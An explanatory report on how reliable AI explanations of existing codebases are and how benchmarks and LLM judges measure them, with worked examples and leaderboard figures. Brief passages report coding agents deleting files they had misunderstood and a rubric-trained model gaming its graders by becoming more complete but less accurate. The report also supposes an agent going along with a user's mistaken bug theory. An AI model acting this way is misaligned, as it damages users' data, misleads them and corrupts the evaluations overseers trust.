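# How reliable are AI explanations of existing code, and how can they be checked with tests?

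## What does it mean for an explanation of code to be accurate?

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of software does, how its parts work together, or why its authors wrote it that way. Programmers used to get these explanations from colleagues and manuals, but they increasingly ask AI systems. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 15 graded questions about real code, cites a 2025 survey of developers in which searching for answers was the most common use of AI.

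An explanation is accurate if everything in it is true of the code. An accurate explanation can still leave out a fact the programmer needed, so people who grade explanations usually look at completeness as well. Accuracy can be hard to check because a single paragraph often mixes claims that can be tested by running the code with claims that can't.

### How a coding agent produces an explanation

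A codebase, or repository, is all the files of a software project and their recorded history. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathered questions about 50 active public codebases. These averaged about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code, and few people read that much before making a change.

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the training data at billions or trillions of examples. For the models that programmers use, this data includes a lot of public code. A coding assistant is a product that lets programmers ask such a model questions about code and give it coding tasks. A coding agent is a coding assistant that can itself search files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

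The difference is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in. Without tools, a model can only produce text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both scaffolds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" only for the part that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and "scaffold" for the tools and extra modules, but one word can cover both.

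Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold*. Every agent that lets the model choose its own next step also lets it read, search, edit and run code. In Aider, one of the 13, the user chooses the files, and the model never opens one on its own. The same model can therefore see quite different parts of a codebase in different agents.

Suppose a programmer asks how an online shop calculates its delivery charges. A typical agent searches the codebase for words like "shipping", opens some of the matching files, follows names from those files into others, perhaps runs some code, and then writes an answer. Anthropic describes Claude Code as working in three phases (gather context, act, verify) and adds that a question about a codebase "might only need context gathering". So an agent may explain code without running it.

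An agent's answer about code draws partly on the files it opened and partly on what the model learned in training. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately by giving four models 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects, once with no access to the code and once with the code but without its comments and documentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.50 from memory alone and 0.86 with the code. The score from memory is impressive but also a little worrying, because readers can't tell by looking at a sentence whether the model remembered it or got it from reading the code.

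These were famous projects, and memory helps less with obscure ones. The benchmark *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) uses lesser-known codebases and leaves out questions that models could answer without exploring the code. On the remaining questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 13 points higher when it explored the code than when it answered directly, though the filtering accounts for some of that gap. To write the reference answers, the researchers had Claude Code cite file paths and line ranges for its claims, which at least shows a reader where to look.

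### An example

Here is an invented function from the online shop, written in the programming language Python. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result.

```python
def shipping_fee(total, member=False):
    # Orders of 50 or more ship free.
    if member or total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The inputs are the order's total in dollars and whether the customer is a member of the shop's loyalty scheme (no by default). The line that begins with # is a comment, a note for readers that the computer ignores. The fee is 0 if the customer is a member or the total is greater than 50. Otherwise it is 5.

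| A sentence about `shipping_fee` | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A non-member with a 50-dollar order pays 5 dollars." | True | 50 is not greater than 50 |
| "A non-member with a 50-dollar order pays nothing." | False | The comment suggests it, but the code charges 5 |
| "Orders above 50 dollars ship free." | Incomplete | True, but members ship free at any total |
| "Members ship free because the shop wants them to order more often." | Untestable | No run of the function can reveal the reason |

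Anyone who reads the comment and skims the rest could easily make the mistake in the false sentence. The untestable sentence may well be right, but the shop's owners could have had a different reason for the rule, and the code would look identical.

### The kinds of claim an explanation makes

Claims about what a line or a function does are the most local. Five lines of code contain all the evidence for "a 50-dollar order pays 5 dollars". But even local claims can depend on code from elsewhere, because most programs use libraries, which are ready-made code that other people maintain. Mohammad and colleagues separate questions about a project's own behaviour from questions about a library's behaviour within it, the values of variables, and speed.

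An explanation may also make claims about how data moves between files, and it could get these wrong even if it describes each file correctly. The code in `shipping_fee` doesn't show whether `total` includes tax, or whether the shop has already taken off a discount. To find out, a reader has to check the file that calls the function, and perhaps a third file that computed the number. In real programs the path can be longer. *SWE Atlas*, Scale AI's benchmark for coding agents, includes a question about how a command typed in another window reaches a running copy of kitty, a program for typing commands to a computer. The command passes through a communication channel between two processes and through code in two programming languages.

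Claims about run time concern how the whole program behaves with its real settings, data and network. Whether the shop charges the fee twice when a customer clicks the payment button twice depends on timing and on parts of the system far from these five lines. Scale Labs gives a question about maddy, a mail server: if the receiving server never responds, what exact sequence of connection attempts follows, and how long does each one take to time out? A careful reader of the code can make a good guess. In *SWE Atlas*, the paper behind the benchmark, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) designed their questions so that an agent has to start the application and trace the data through it before answering.

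Claims about why somebody chose a design are the hardest to verify, because the code itself doesn't always show the reason. It may be in a comment, the project's history or an old discussion, or only in the memory of someone who has left the company. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models answering from memory alone scored highest on "why" questions (0.54, against 0.48 to 0.50 for "what", "where" and "how" questions). Once the models had the code, they scored lowest on "why" questions (0.84, against 0.86 to 0.87). The differences are small, and the code could in principle answer all of these questions. On a separate set of 100 questions that do need the documentation, restoring the documentation raised the average score from 0.86 to 0.93.

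### Behaviour and intent

Behaviour is what code does when it runs, and intent is what its authors meant it to do. In `shipping_fee`, the comment matches the code except when the total is exactly 50 dollars. We can't tell from the function alone which one is wrong. If the comment records the shop's policy, the code has a bug. If the shop changed its policy and nobody updated the comment, the code is fine and the comment is out of date.

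The sentence "a non-member with a 50-dollar order pays nothing" is false as a description of what the code does, but it may be true of what the programmer intended. Someone looking for the cause of a customer's complaint needs to know the behaviour, while someone rewriting the shop from scratch may need the intent more. A good explanation states both separately, for example by saying that the code charges 5 dollars at exactly 50, although shipping should be free according to the comment.

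Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* that language models often describe confidently what code is meant to do while missing details of what it does. For example, the function `get_min` returns the first item of a heap, a way of storing data that keeps the smallest item at the front. When the researchers changed it to return the last item, GPT-4 still summarised it as returning the smallest. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model did far better in the same study. Even GPT-4 sometimes noticed such changes. When the researchers altered a sorting function to split a list at one third of its length instead of the middle, GPT-4's summary described the change and called it a mistake.

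Names and comments are decent evidence of what code is meant to do, but weaker evidence of what it actually does. They are also hard to avoid. After Zhang and colleagues removed every comment, the code still contained names like `validate_email_format`, which reveal a function's purpose before anyone reads its body.

### False statements and omissions

An explanation can mislead by stating something false or by omitting a detail, which the reader may then fill in wrongly. Khatib and colleagues found both kinds of error in summaries of a helper function that looks up which group an item belongs to. In one trial they reversed a comparison, and the summary still described the original logic, which was now false. In another they deleted the value the function returns, which breaks the program. Neither the summary from before the change nor the one from after it mentioned that value, so the researchers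 counted the result as missing detail. It could also be counted as a false statement, because the later summary still described the function as finding the group's representative, which the broken version no longer returns. The two kinds of error are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the table above.

An explanation that included everything would be about as long as the code, so a missing detail counts as an omission only if the person asking needed it. Raghavendra and colleagues asked why replies in SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4, working in Codex, set up the database, added two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies through the system and recorded where each one went. All of this was correct, but the answer failed because the agent never tried a reply that matched no contact, which the reference answer required.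 That standard is strict, and the missing case is arguably slightly outside the question.

False statements seem worse than omissions, other things being equal, and Mohammad and colleagues deduct more marks for them. But an assistant can avoid false statements by claiming very little. Among the 20 models from 2025 that they graded, those that made false statements least often mostly scored lower overall because they left out too much. Grok 4 was the exception.

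The wording of an answer matters much less than its content. One question from Mohammad and colleagues is whether two ways of looking up a table entry differ. "Yes, if the entry is missing" and "No, if the entry is there" are equally good answers. Fluency is also a poor guide to accuracy. Yang and colleagues scored 20 models separately on clarity and on the required facts, and all 20 did better on clarity.

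### Tests and oracles

A test is a program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected one, for instance that `shipping_fee(50)` returns 5. The source of the expected result is called the oracle. This test passes if its oracle is the code's present behaviour. A test that used the comment as its oracle would expect 0, and the code would fail it.

A test can settle a claim about one input, but no single run can show that an explanation of a whole codebase is correct, because its correctness depends on many facts across the code. Yang and colleagues call this an oracle problem. Graders therefore break explanations into separate facts, some of which can be tested. Mohammad and colleagues wrote small runnable examples to prove their own answers correct before they graded anyone else's.

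### Why accuracy matters

People rely on explanations when they change code. A programmer who believes that 50-dollar orders ship free might say so on the checkout page, and the shop would then charge customers for shipping it had told them was free. Another, who has read only that orders above 50 dollars ship free, might remove the check for members while tidying up the function. Khatib and colleagues warn that a bad summary can lead to a wrong conclusion and then to a defect. Automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes it more likely that nobody catches the error.

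An agent may base its next edit or command on its own explanation of the files it has read, without a person ever seeing that explanation. Interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where, according to Anthropic, an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is usually easy to undo, but those copies do not cover databases or other remote systems. A misreading that would only require a follow-up question in conversation can cause data loss in those systems, and agents have deleted files that they had misunderstood.

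## How is the accuracy of an explanation measured?

Researchers have to grade many explanations of code to find out how often they are right, and checking each one against the code by hand is slow. They have tried comparing the wording with a reference text, asking people or another language model to grade the explanations, and running code that a model rebuilt from them. The choice of method can change the score for the same answers by 15 percentage points.

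### Word overlap with a reference text

BLEU, the best known of the older methods, was originally designed for machine translation. It measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short (Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models for Code Summarization*). For code, the reference is usually a comment written by a programmer.

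For the earlier `shipping_fee` function, the reference sentence might be "A non-member with a 50-dollar order pays 5 dollars." The false sentence "A non-member with a 50-dollar order pays nothing" shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 6 of its 7 word pairs, 5 of its 6 three-word sequences and 4 of its 5 four-word sequences. The usual version of BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of these four fractions (0.84) by the penalty for shortness (0.88), which gives 0.74 out of 1. The sentence "Customers outside the loyalty scheme still owe the shipping fee at exactly fifty" is true but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

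A high BLEU score therefore means that the wording is similar, but a low score can have many causes. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that, on single sentences, other automatic measures match people's judgements of similarity better than BLEU does. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) describes an experiment in which BLEU scores did not correlate with how well readers understood the code.

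Small differences in BLEU are especially hard to interpret. According to research summarised in *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a gap of less than two points (out of 100) between two systems is not a reliable sign that people would prefer one of them. Yet the code models that Szalontai and colleagues compare on BLEU all score between about 18 and 22. Researchers still use BLEU because it takes few resources to compute and gives the same result every time. *PassSum* (2026), for example, reports BLEU and two similar measures, but adds a human evaluation because such scores may not reflect quality.

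### Human labelling

Human graders can recognise when two differently worded sentences make the same claim, and they can check the code when they are unsure. But grading by hand takes a lot of work. For *PassSum*, five graduate students with at least four years of Java experience graded summaries of 200 pieces of code. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) calls human evaluation labour-intensive and says researchers seldom do it.

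In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent about 500 person-hours deciding 2,458 times whether a model's output met a single requirement, or about 12 minutes per decision. Two groups labelled everything independently and agreed on only 90.4% of these yes-or-no decisions, even after the researchers had removed the ambiguous requirements.

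### Regenerating the code

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEvalExplain, a benchmark that grades explanations without a reference text or a human reader. A model explains a correct function, then rewrites the function from its own explanation without seeing the original. The benchmark runs the new code against tests and reports the share of attempts that pass them all.

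The benchmark has 164 short exercises in each of six programming languages. To stop models from pasting the code into the explanation, the researchers deleted any passage of 20 or more characters that matched the solution. They also limited each explanation to the length of the exercise's original description. GPT-4 scored 64.6% on the Python exercises, compared with 86.6% when it wrote the code from the original descriptions.

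This method can catch errors in explanations that get high BLEU scores. Suppose an explanation of `shipping_fee` says that orders of 50 dollars or more ship free, but the original function charges for shipping at exactly 50. The function rebuilt from the explanation will charge nothing at 50, so a test at that amount will fail. Tests at 20 and 80 dollars would pass, so catching the error depends on someone having chosen the right input.

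A low score can also have causes other than a wrong explanation. Two of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues tested scored zero because they wrote code when asked for an explanation, and others wrote so much that the length limit cut them off. A poor explanation can also score well if the model recognises a famous exercise and rebuilds it from memory. The method doesn't measure whether an explanation gives the reasons for a design, because the rebuilt code can pass every test without them. It also doesn't work for whole codebases, because a useful explanation of a large codebase leaves out nearly everything a programmer would need to rebuild it.

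### One overall score from an LLM judge

For questions about whole codebases, most researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In the simplest version, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer and gives an overall score. In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 award up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. They told the judge to be strict and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

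Unlike BLEU, a judge can give credit for a correct paraphrase, but the total score mixes accuracy with other qualities. When the model Kimi K2 answered without access to the code, it got only 7.4 of 20 points for correctness and 4.9 for completeness. It still scored 51 out of 100 overall because it got 31 points for relevance and clarity. A reader who saw only the total might think that about half of what the model said was right.

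Zhang and colleagues scored accuracy, completeness and specificity (whether an answer names particular files and functions), but left out clarity. Once models had access to the code, they almost always scored close to full marks for specificity, so a third of the score is nearly constant and raises every total.

Peng, Shi and colleagues also asked three professional engineers to grade answers that GPT-5.1 produced with five different set-ups. The engineers gave higher marks than the judge (82 against 71 for the best set-up), but they ranked the five set-ups in the same order. I think this is decent evidence that overall scores can be used to compare systems, but not that they can be read as the percentage of an answer that is correct.

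Judges may also favour long answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers padded answers without adding facts, and several judges tended to prefer the padded version. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such preference in 21 judges on a different test, but warns against generalising from that result. The strength of this preference probably depends on the judge and the task.

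### A rubric marked by an LLM judge

A rubric, or checklist, replaces the overall score with a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. For `shipping_fee`, it could have three items: non-members pay 5 dollars on orders of 50 dollars or less, orders above 50 dollars ship free, and members always get free shipping. The judge marks each item separately, so a reader can see which facts an answer lacks.

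In *SWE Atlas*, each item is a yes-or-no question, and some items check that the answer avoids a particular mistake. Three experts reviewed the items, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed any that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Mohammed and colleagues instead start each answer at full marks and deduct points for errors and omissions. They revised their rubrics after reading sample answers, and each rubric took about 12 person-hours, which helps explain why they have only 15 questions.

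Judges make mistakes on individual items too. Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 judges on the work of coding agents, using a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet requirements. The best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%, close to the human annotators' 90.5%.

Different judges make different mistakes, though. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes overlooked missing steps. Judges also commonly give full credit for an item that is only partly met. If an item asked for both the fee at exactly 50 dollars and the exemption for members, a judge might accept an answer that mentions only the fee. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that such partly met items made up 36% of the credit judges wrongly gave on medical and scientific questions.

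### How RepoProbe works

RepoProbe, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, takes its questions from GitHub Discussions, the forums for code projects hosted on GitHub. The researchers avoided bug reports because these often contain error messages and file names that point straight to the relevant code. They collected 5,233 answered discussions from popular projects created since January 2024, a cutoff meant to reduce the chance that models had seen the projects in training.

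Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected 2,613 discussions about understanding code. Where a question or answer relied on a link, the model added a summary of the linked page to the text. It also wrote a checklist for each question, based on the answer that the project's maintainers or the person asking had accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 then checked that the code and the question together contained enough evidence for each checklist item, which left 1,107 candidates. Human experts inspected a subset, and this last stage removed more than half of the candidates, mostly because a model could have answered them without understanding the codebase. The final set has 500 questions about 50 codebases in 15 programming languages.

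Each checklist is worth 10 points. One to four items about facts share 9 points, with more points for more important facts, and some items allow partial credit. The last point is for clarity and organisation. Yang and colleagues report the knowledge and clarity scores separately, so good writing can't make up for missing facts. The separation isn't perfect, because the clarity point also covers severe fabrications.

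Every model answers in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges every answer. For each item, the judge must write its reason before choosing one of the permitted scores. The researchers left Sonnet 4.5 out of the test, so it never graded its own answers.

RepoProbe's judge marks the whole checklist at once, which saves money but may reduce accuracy. When Peng, Qi and colleagues had judges mark four or five items at once on coding agents' long action logs, every judge they tried got worse, often by more than 10 points. On research reports, which are much shorter, the effect was small and mixed. RepoProbe's judge reads finished answers, so its loss of accuracy is probably closer to the loss on reports. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, avoids the problem by judging each item separately.

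### The same answers under two methods

Yang and colleagues compared their checklist with overall scoring. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade answers from three models five times with each method. The overall score used the five-part scoring from *SWE-QA*. The standard deviation in the table shows how much the result varied between the five runs.

| Model that wrote the answers | Overall score | Standard deviation | Checklist score | Standard deviation |
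|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3% | 2.9 | 76.3% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.4% | 3.5 | 71.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 3.3 | 65.6% | 2.4 |

Checklist scores were lower than overall scores for all three models, but the models' ranking was the same. Overall scores varied about twice as much as checklist scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 1.4 times as much for Gemini 3 Pro.

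Individual answers show where the variation comes from. One run of overall scoring gave an answer 50% because a claim in it seemed to contradict the reference. Another run gave the same answer 90%, treating the claim as a correct elaboration. With the checklist, all five runs found that the answer had left out the second of two solutions. For a different answer, two runs of overall scoring both gave 80%, but one judged it not detailed enough and the other judged it too detailed.

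I find this fairly convincing on stability, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and repeated runs of the same judge would not reveal that. GPT-5.2 also has a checklist score of 76.3% in this experiment but 62.7% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### How the pass mark sets the headline number

Once a judge has marked the items, researchers can turn the marks into a score by averaging the share of items met or by counting only the answers that meet every item. *SWE Atlas* uses the second method and calls the result the task resolve rate. Scale Labs describes this as the strictest threshold, and it makes a big difference to the score.

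Suppose a rubric has 12 items, and a model's answers meet each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average score is 95%, but if an answer must meet all 12 items to pass, only about 54% of answers pass (0.95¹²). The table shows how the share of passing answers depends on the pass mark.

| Chance of meeting each item | All 12 items needed | At least 11 needed | At least 10 needed |
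|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 66% | 89% |
| 95% | 54% | 88% | 98% |
| 99% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |

The share of fully correct answers also depends on the number of items. A RepoProbe checklist can contain at most four facts, and with four items the same 95% would give 81% fully correct answers. Rubrics in *SWE Atlas* are much longer. Raghavendra and colleagues report an average of 10.5 items per question about a codebase, while *AgentRadio* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports 12.3.

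Real items are not independent, because an agent may find or miss five facts at once depending on whether it opens the right file. If a model meets each of 12 items 95% of the time, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 40%, if no answer misses more than one item, to 95%, if every answer that misses one item misses all 12. Yang and colleagues saw a noticeable number of answers with scores near zero, which suggests that misses tend to occur together.

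Published results show the same gap between average scores and full marks. On RepoProbe, GPT-5.2 averaged 62.7% but got full marks on only 26% of questions. The best models that Mohammed and colleagues tested averaged almost 70%, but none answered more than two of the 15 questions completely correctly in every trial. A strict pass mark also treats very different failures alike. On the *SWE Atlas* question about misdirected replies in SimpleLogin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% on the rubric and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33%, but both count as failures.

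Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each item that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a 12-item question will fail 46% of the time. Taking a majority vote over several runs removes some of these mistakes, but not those the judge makes every time. In tests by Peng, Qi and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

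Which score is more useful depends on the reader. Someone about to delete a database table needs every relevant fact to be right, so the strict score seems more useful to them. Someone who only wants to know which file to open first can get a lot of use from an answer that meets 10 of 12 items.

### Wrong references and long answers

Every method that compares an answer with a reference inherits the reference's mistakes. RepoProbe's references are accepted answers from discussions, and an answer can solve one person's problem while leaving out other correct information. A model that gives a different but equally valid explanation may lose marks. Human graders don't necessarily fix this, since the engineers who graded answers for *SWE-QA* could see the reference answer.

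Models also write many of the reference answers. For *SWE-QA*, human experts drafted answers with a model's help and then revised them, changing about 42 words in answers that average 267. Zhang and colleagues used no human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote their reference answers, and an automatic check found small discrepancies in 61.6% of them, but they kept those answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the four models they tested, so writing the references could have given it an advantage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same on the main measure, so any advantage on that measure was probably small.

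A conflict of interest can remain even when a judge doesn't grade its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote RepoProbe's checklists and marks the answers, and three other Claude models are among those tested. If models from one maker tend to mention the same facts, the Claude models could benefit. The rubrics by Mohammed and colleagues avoid this problem because people wrote them, but with only 15 questions, the differences between the top models were too small to be statistically significant.

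Rubrics tend to favor long answers even when the judge doesn't, because an answer that makes more claims is more likely to include the required ones. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to score well on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without one preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on explanations of code, but I expect a similar result wherever a rubric mostly gives points for including facts.

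On RepoProbe, an answer that contains all the required facts but also makes a false claim about something else may lose only the clarity point and score 9 out of 10. *SWE Atlas* has items that penalise particular mistakes, but they cover only mistakes its experts anticipated.

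## How often are explanations of existing codebases right?

On the most demanding public test of code explanations, the best coding agent gave a fully correct answer to 63% of questions in October 2026. Scores on several other benchmarks are higher, at roughly 70% to 90%, but those benchmarks are marked more leniently, and most tested older models on code the models had probably seen in training. Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI correctly answers ordinary questions about ordinary codebases, although the benchmarks narrow the range a little.

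### SWE Atlas Codebase QnA

The 63% comes from Codebase QnA, the explanation part of the SWE Atlas benchmark. It has 124 questions about 11 open-source codebases in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. They include a mail server, a load-testing tool and a program that scans code for leaked passwords. Raghavendra and colleagues had software engineers study each codebase before writing questions about it. About 35% of the questions are about how the parts of a system fit together, 30% are about the cause of some confusing behaviour, and 23% are the kind a new team member would ask. The rest are about security or the use of a library.

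The engineers deliberately left the questions vague, so an agent has to find the relevant files itself. Answering the questions also requires running the program, so each agent works in a container, an isolated copy of the project with the necessary software installed.

Agents may write temporary scripts, but they have to delete them afterwards. According to *SWE-Atlas QnA*, Scale AI's description of the questions, an automatic check fails any attempt that leaves a change in the code, even if the explanation is perfect. That seems reasonable, because someone who asks how a program works hasn't asked for changes to it. However, a few failures may have nothing to do with the explanation.

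Claude Opus 4.5 judges each answer against a rubric, and an answer fails if it misses any item. The rubrics average 12.3 items, according to the leaderboard.

### A question about strange timings

One of the questions concerns k6, a tool that sends large numbers of requests to a website to test how it performs under load. The person asking has noticed several oddities in the timings k6 reports and suspects a bug in the measuring code, perhaps a race condition (a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first). They want to know whether they can trust the timings at all, and whether they should report any of this to the developers.

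Raghavendra and colleagues have published five items from the rubric for this question, one for each oddity.

| What the person noticed | What the answer must explain |
|---|---|
| After the first request, the times for connecting and for setting up encryption are exactly 0 | k6 reuses the open connection, so there is nothing to set up |
| The "blocked" time is sometimes 500 milliseconds and sometimes almost 0 | The request is waiting for a free connection |
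| On one Windows machine, all the timings are occasionally 0 | The Windows timer is too coarse and gives identical timestamps, so there is no race condition to fix |
| k6 marks a connection as new, but its timestamps leave no time for connecting | This is a documented quirk of Go's standard library, which can reuse a connection that an earlier request abandoned |
| The signals for the start and end of connecting appear several times in one request | The program tries two versions of the internet protocol at once |

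Each oddity has a harmless cause, but the person asking has half decided that the measuring code is broken, and the question leads the agent towards that wrong answer. An agent that agrees will get most of the items wrong. Programmers often ask questions based on a mistaken theory.

Suppose an agent explains four of the oddities correctly but wrongly agrees that the Windows timings come from a race condition. It fails, even though it has cleared up most of the person's confusion. The strict pass mark makes some sense, because the person would now report a bug that doesn't exist, something they were trying to avoid.

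This question may not require running k6. Several of the explanations are general knowledge about how Go programs handle connections, and an engineer who knew Go well might recognise them from the description. Running k6 would still help to confirm that they apply here.

### The best score so far

On 22 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code had the top score in the results table, 63.17%, which corresponds to 235 passes in 372 attempts, with three attempts at each question. The leaderboard's introduction still gives a pass rate of about 30%, which earlier models achieved. The best score in Raghavendra and colleagues' table at the end of May was 45.43%, so the top score rose by almost 18 points in under five months. The October table has no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, and nobody seems to have published their scores elsewhere, so the best available agent may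 well score above 63%.

The table gives a margin of error of about 5 points, and the next two entries fall within it. That margin is probably too small, because it treats all 372 attempts as independent, but an agent that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. If the three attempts at a question always had the same result, there would be only 124 independent results, and the margin would be about 8.5 points. The right margin is between about 5 and 8.5 points.

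Agents aren't perfectly consistent either. In the benchmark paper, Raghavendra and colleagues report how often an agent passed all three attempts at a task, but only for SWE Atlas as a whole, which also includes writing tests and reorganising code. GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of its attempts, but all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. A programmer who asks the same question on two days could therefore get a correct explanation on the first and a wrong one on the second.

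Some of the failures must also come from mistakes by the judge, Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers compared it with human graders on 200 decisions, the agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but even rare mistakes add up over 12 items. They probably lower strong agents' scores more than they raise them, because a faulty answer passes only if the judge overlooks every fault.

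### RubberDuckBench and the models of 2025

RubberDuckBench, the set of 15 questions by Mohammad and colleagues, tested the previous generation of models. The questions come from comments that programmers made while reviewing each other's changes to 13 open-source projects. Five questions each cover Java, Python and C++. The researchers asked each of 20 models every question three times. The paper doesn't mention a scaffold, so the models probably answered from the code they were given and didn't explore the project.

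Three people graded every RubberDuckBench answer by hand. An LLM judge was much less reliable and in some cases was off by more than 20%. Human grading makes the score for any single answer more trustworthy than in most benchmarks, but 15 questions are too few to draw many conclusions about software in general.

One question that shows how the grading works is about the two ways to look up a value in a C++ map, a structure that stores values under keys. If the key is missing, `at` causes an error, while square brackets add a new entry. The question is whether the choice makes a difference at one particular place in the code.

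Here is an invented answer that a C++ textbook would support: "Yes. They differ when the key is missing, because `at` raises an error and the brackets add an entry, so `at` is safer if the key might be absent." This answer would earn 3 of the rubric's 7 points.

| What the rubric looks for | Points available | Points for the textbook answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two operations differ | 2 | 2 |
| They treat missing keys differently, but in this code the key is never missing | 3 | 1 |
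| The lookup is in a method that promises not to change its object, where C++ forbids the brackets | 2 | 0 |

Everything the textbook answer says about C++ in general is right, but it doesn't explain this line. It loses 2 points for presenting missing keys as a concern, when they can't occur in this code. It loses another 2 for never mentioning that the brackets wouldn't compile there, which is the real reason for the choice.

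The best model, Grok 4, averaged 69.29% of the points, and the 20 models together averaged 60.17%. According to the paper, Grok 4 got full marks in at least one of its three attempts on only 3 of the 15 questions. On average, 58.3% of the models' responses contained a false statement. OpenAI's o3, one of the better models overall, made false statements in 10 of 15 answers, and Grok 4 did so in 6.

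The 58.3% includes errors of very different sizes. The textbook answer above would presumably count because it suggests that a key might be missing. Claude Sonnet 4, which was among the worst for false statements, lost about 16 percentage points to them, so a typical false statement spoiled only part of an answer. There seems to be no comparable figure for the models of late 2026. They are much better at exploring code, so the old figure shouldn't be used to describe them.

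The models did better on questions about how a library behaves (63.7%) than on questions about the project's own code (55.0%). There were only five questions of one type and four of the other, so the difference could be chance. But it would make sense if models answer partly from memory, because popular libraries appear in the training data much more often than the internals of a particular project.

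### How memory inflates the scores

Researchers need code they can share, so their benchmarks mostly use public projects. Models' training data usually includes these projects, their documentation, and years of forum posts about them. A model may therefore be able to answer a question about Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites, without opening any of its files. It doesn't have this advantage with a company's private code.

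Peng and colleagues collected 720 questions about 15 Python projects for SWE-QA. (Later papers often cite an earlier version with 576 questions.) GPT-5.1 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, got the best score, 70.79 out of 100. The same model scored 61.41 without access to the code, so exploring the project added only about 9 points. Its score for correctness alone, which leaves out the easy points for clarity and relevance, also rose only modestly, from 9.6 to 12.3 out of 20.

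Twelve of the 15 projects are well known and had already appeared in an older benchmark. The other three come from a newer collection, which models are less likely to have seen in that form. The six models in the study averaged 68.6 on the well-known projects and 65.0 on the newer ones, and Peng and colleagues suggest that memorization may explain the difference. The difference is weak evidence for this because scores vary far more among the well-known projects, from 75.4 for Flask to 62.0 for pylint, which scored lower than any of the three newer projects.

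*SWE-QA-Pro* has 260 questions about 26 little-known Python codebases. To find questions that models couldn't answer from memory, the researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each candidate question without seeing the code, and a judge scored the answers.

Some models score higher than others on everything, so the researchers first put the scores on a common scale. For each model and question, they calculated z = (s − μ) / σ, where s is the model's score on the question, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores on all questions. A question's difficulty is the negative of its average z across the three models. For example, if a model averages 27 points with a standard deviation of 4 and scores 35 on a question, its z is 2. If the other two models have z values of 1.5 and 1, the difficulty is −1.5, which marks the question as easy to answer from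 memory. The researchers dropped such questions and kept the ones that all three models tended to get wrong.

Exploring the code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 13 points, from 27.69 to 40.67 out of 50. This gain is larger than it looks because, as with Kimi K2 on SWE-QA, most of the model's points without the code were for relevance (8.7 out of 10) and clarity (8.1). Correctness rose from 3.3 without the code to 7.3 with it, while relevance and clarity went up by less than a point.

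Part of the gain comes from the filter, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models that decided which questions to keep. Access to the code also helps only the models that search it well. Llama 3.3, an older open model, scored slightly lower when it explored the projects (23.7) than when it didn't (24.3).

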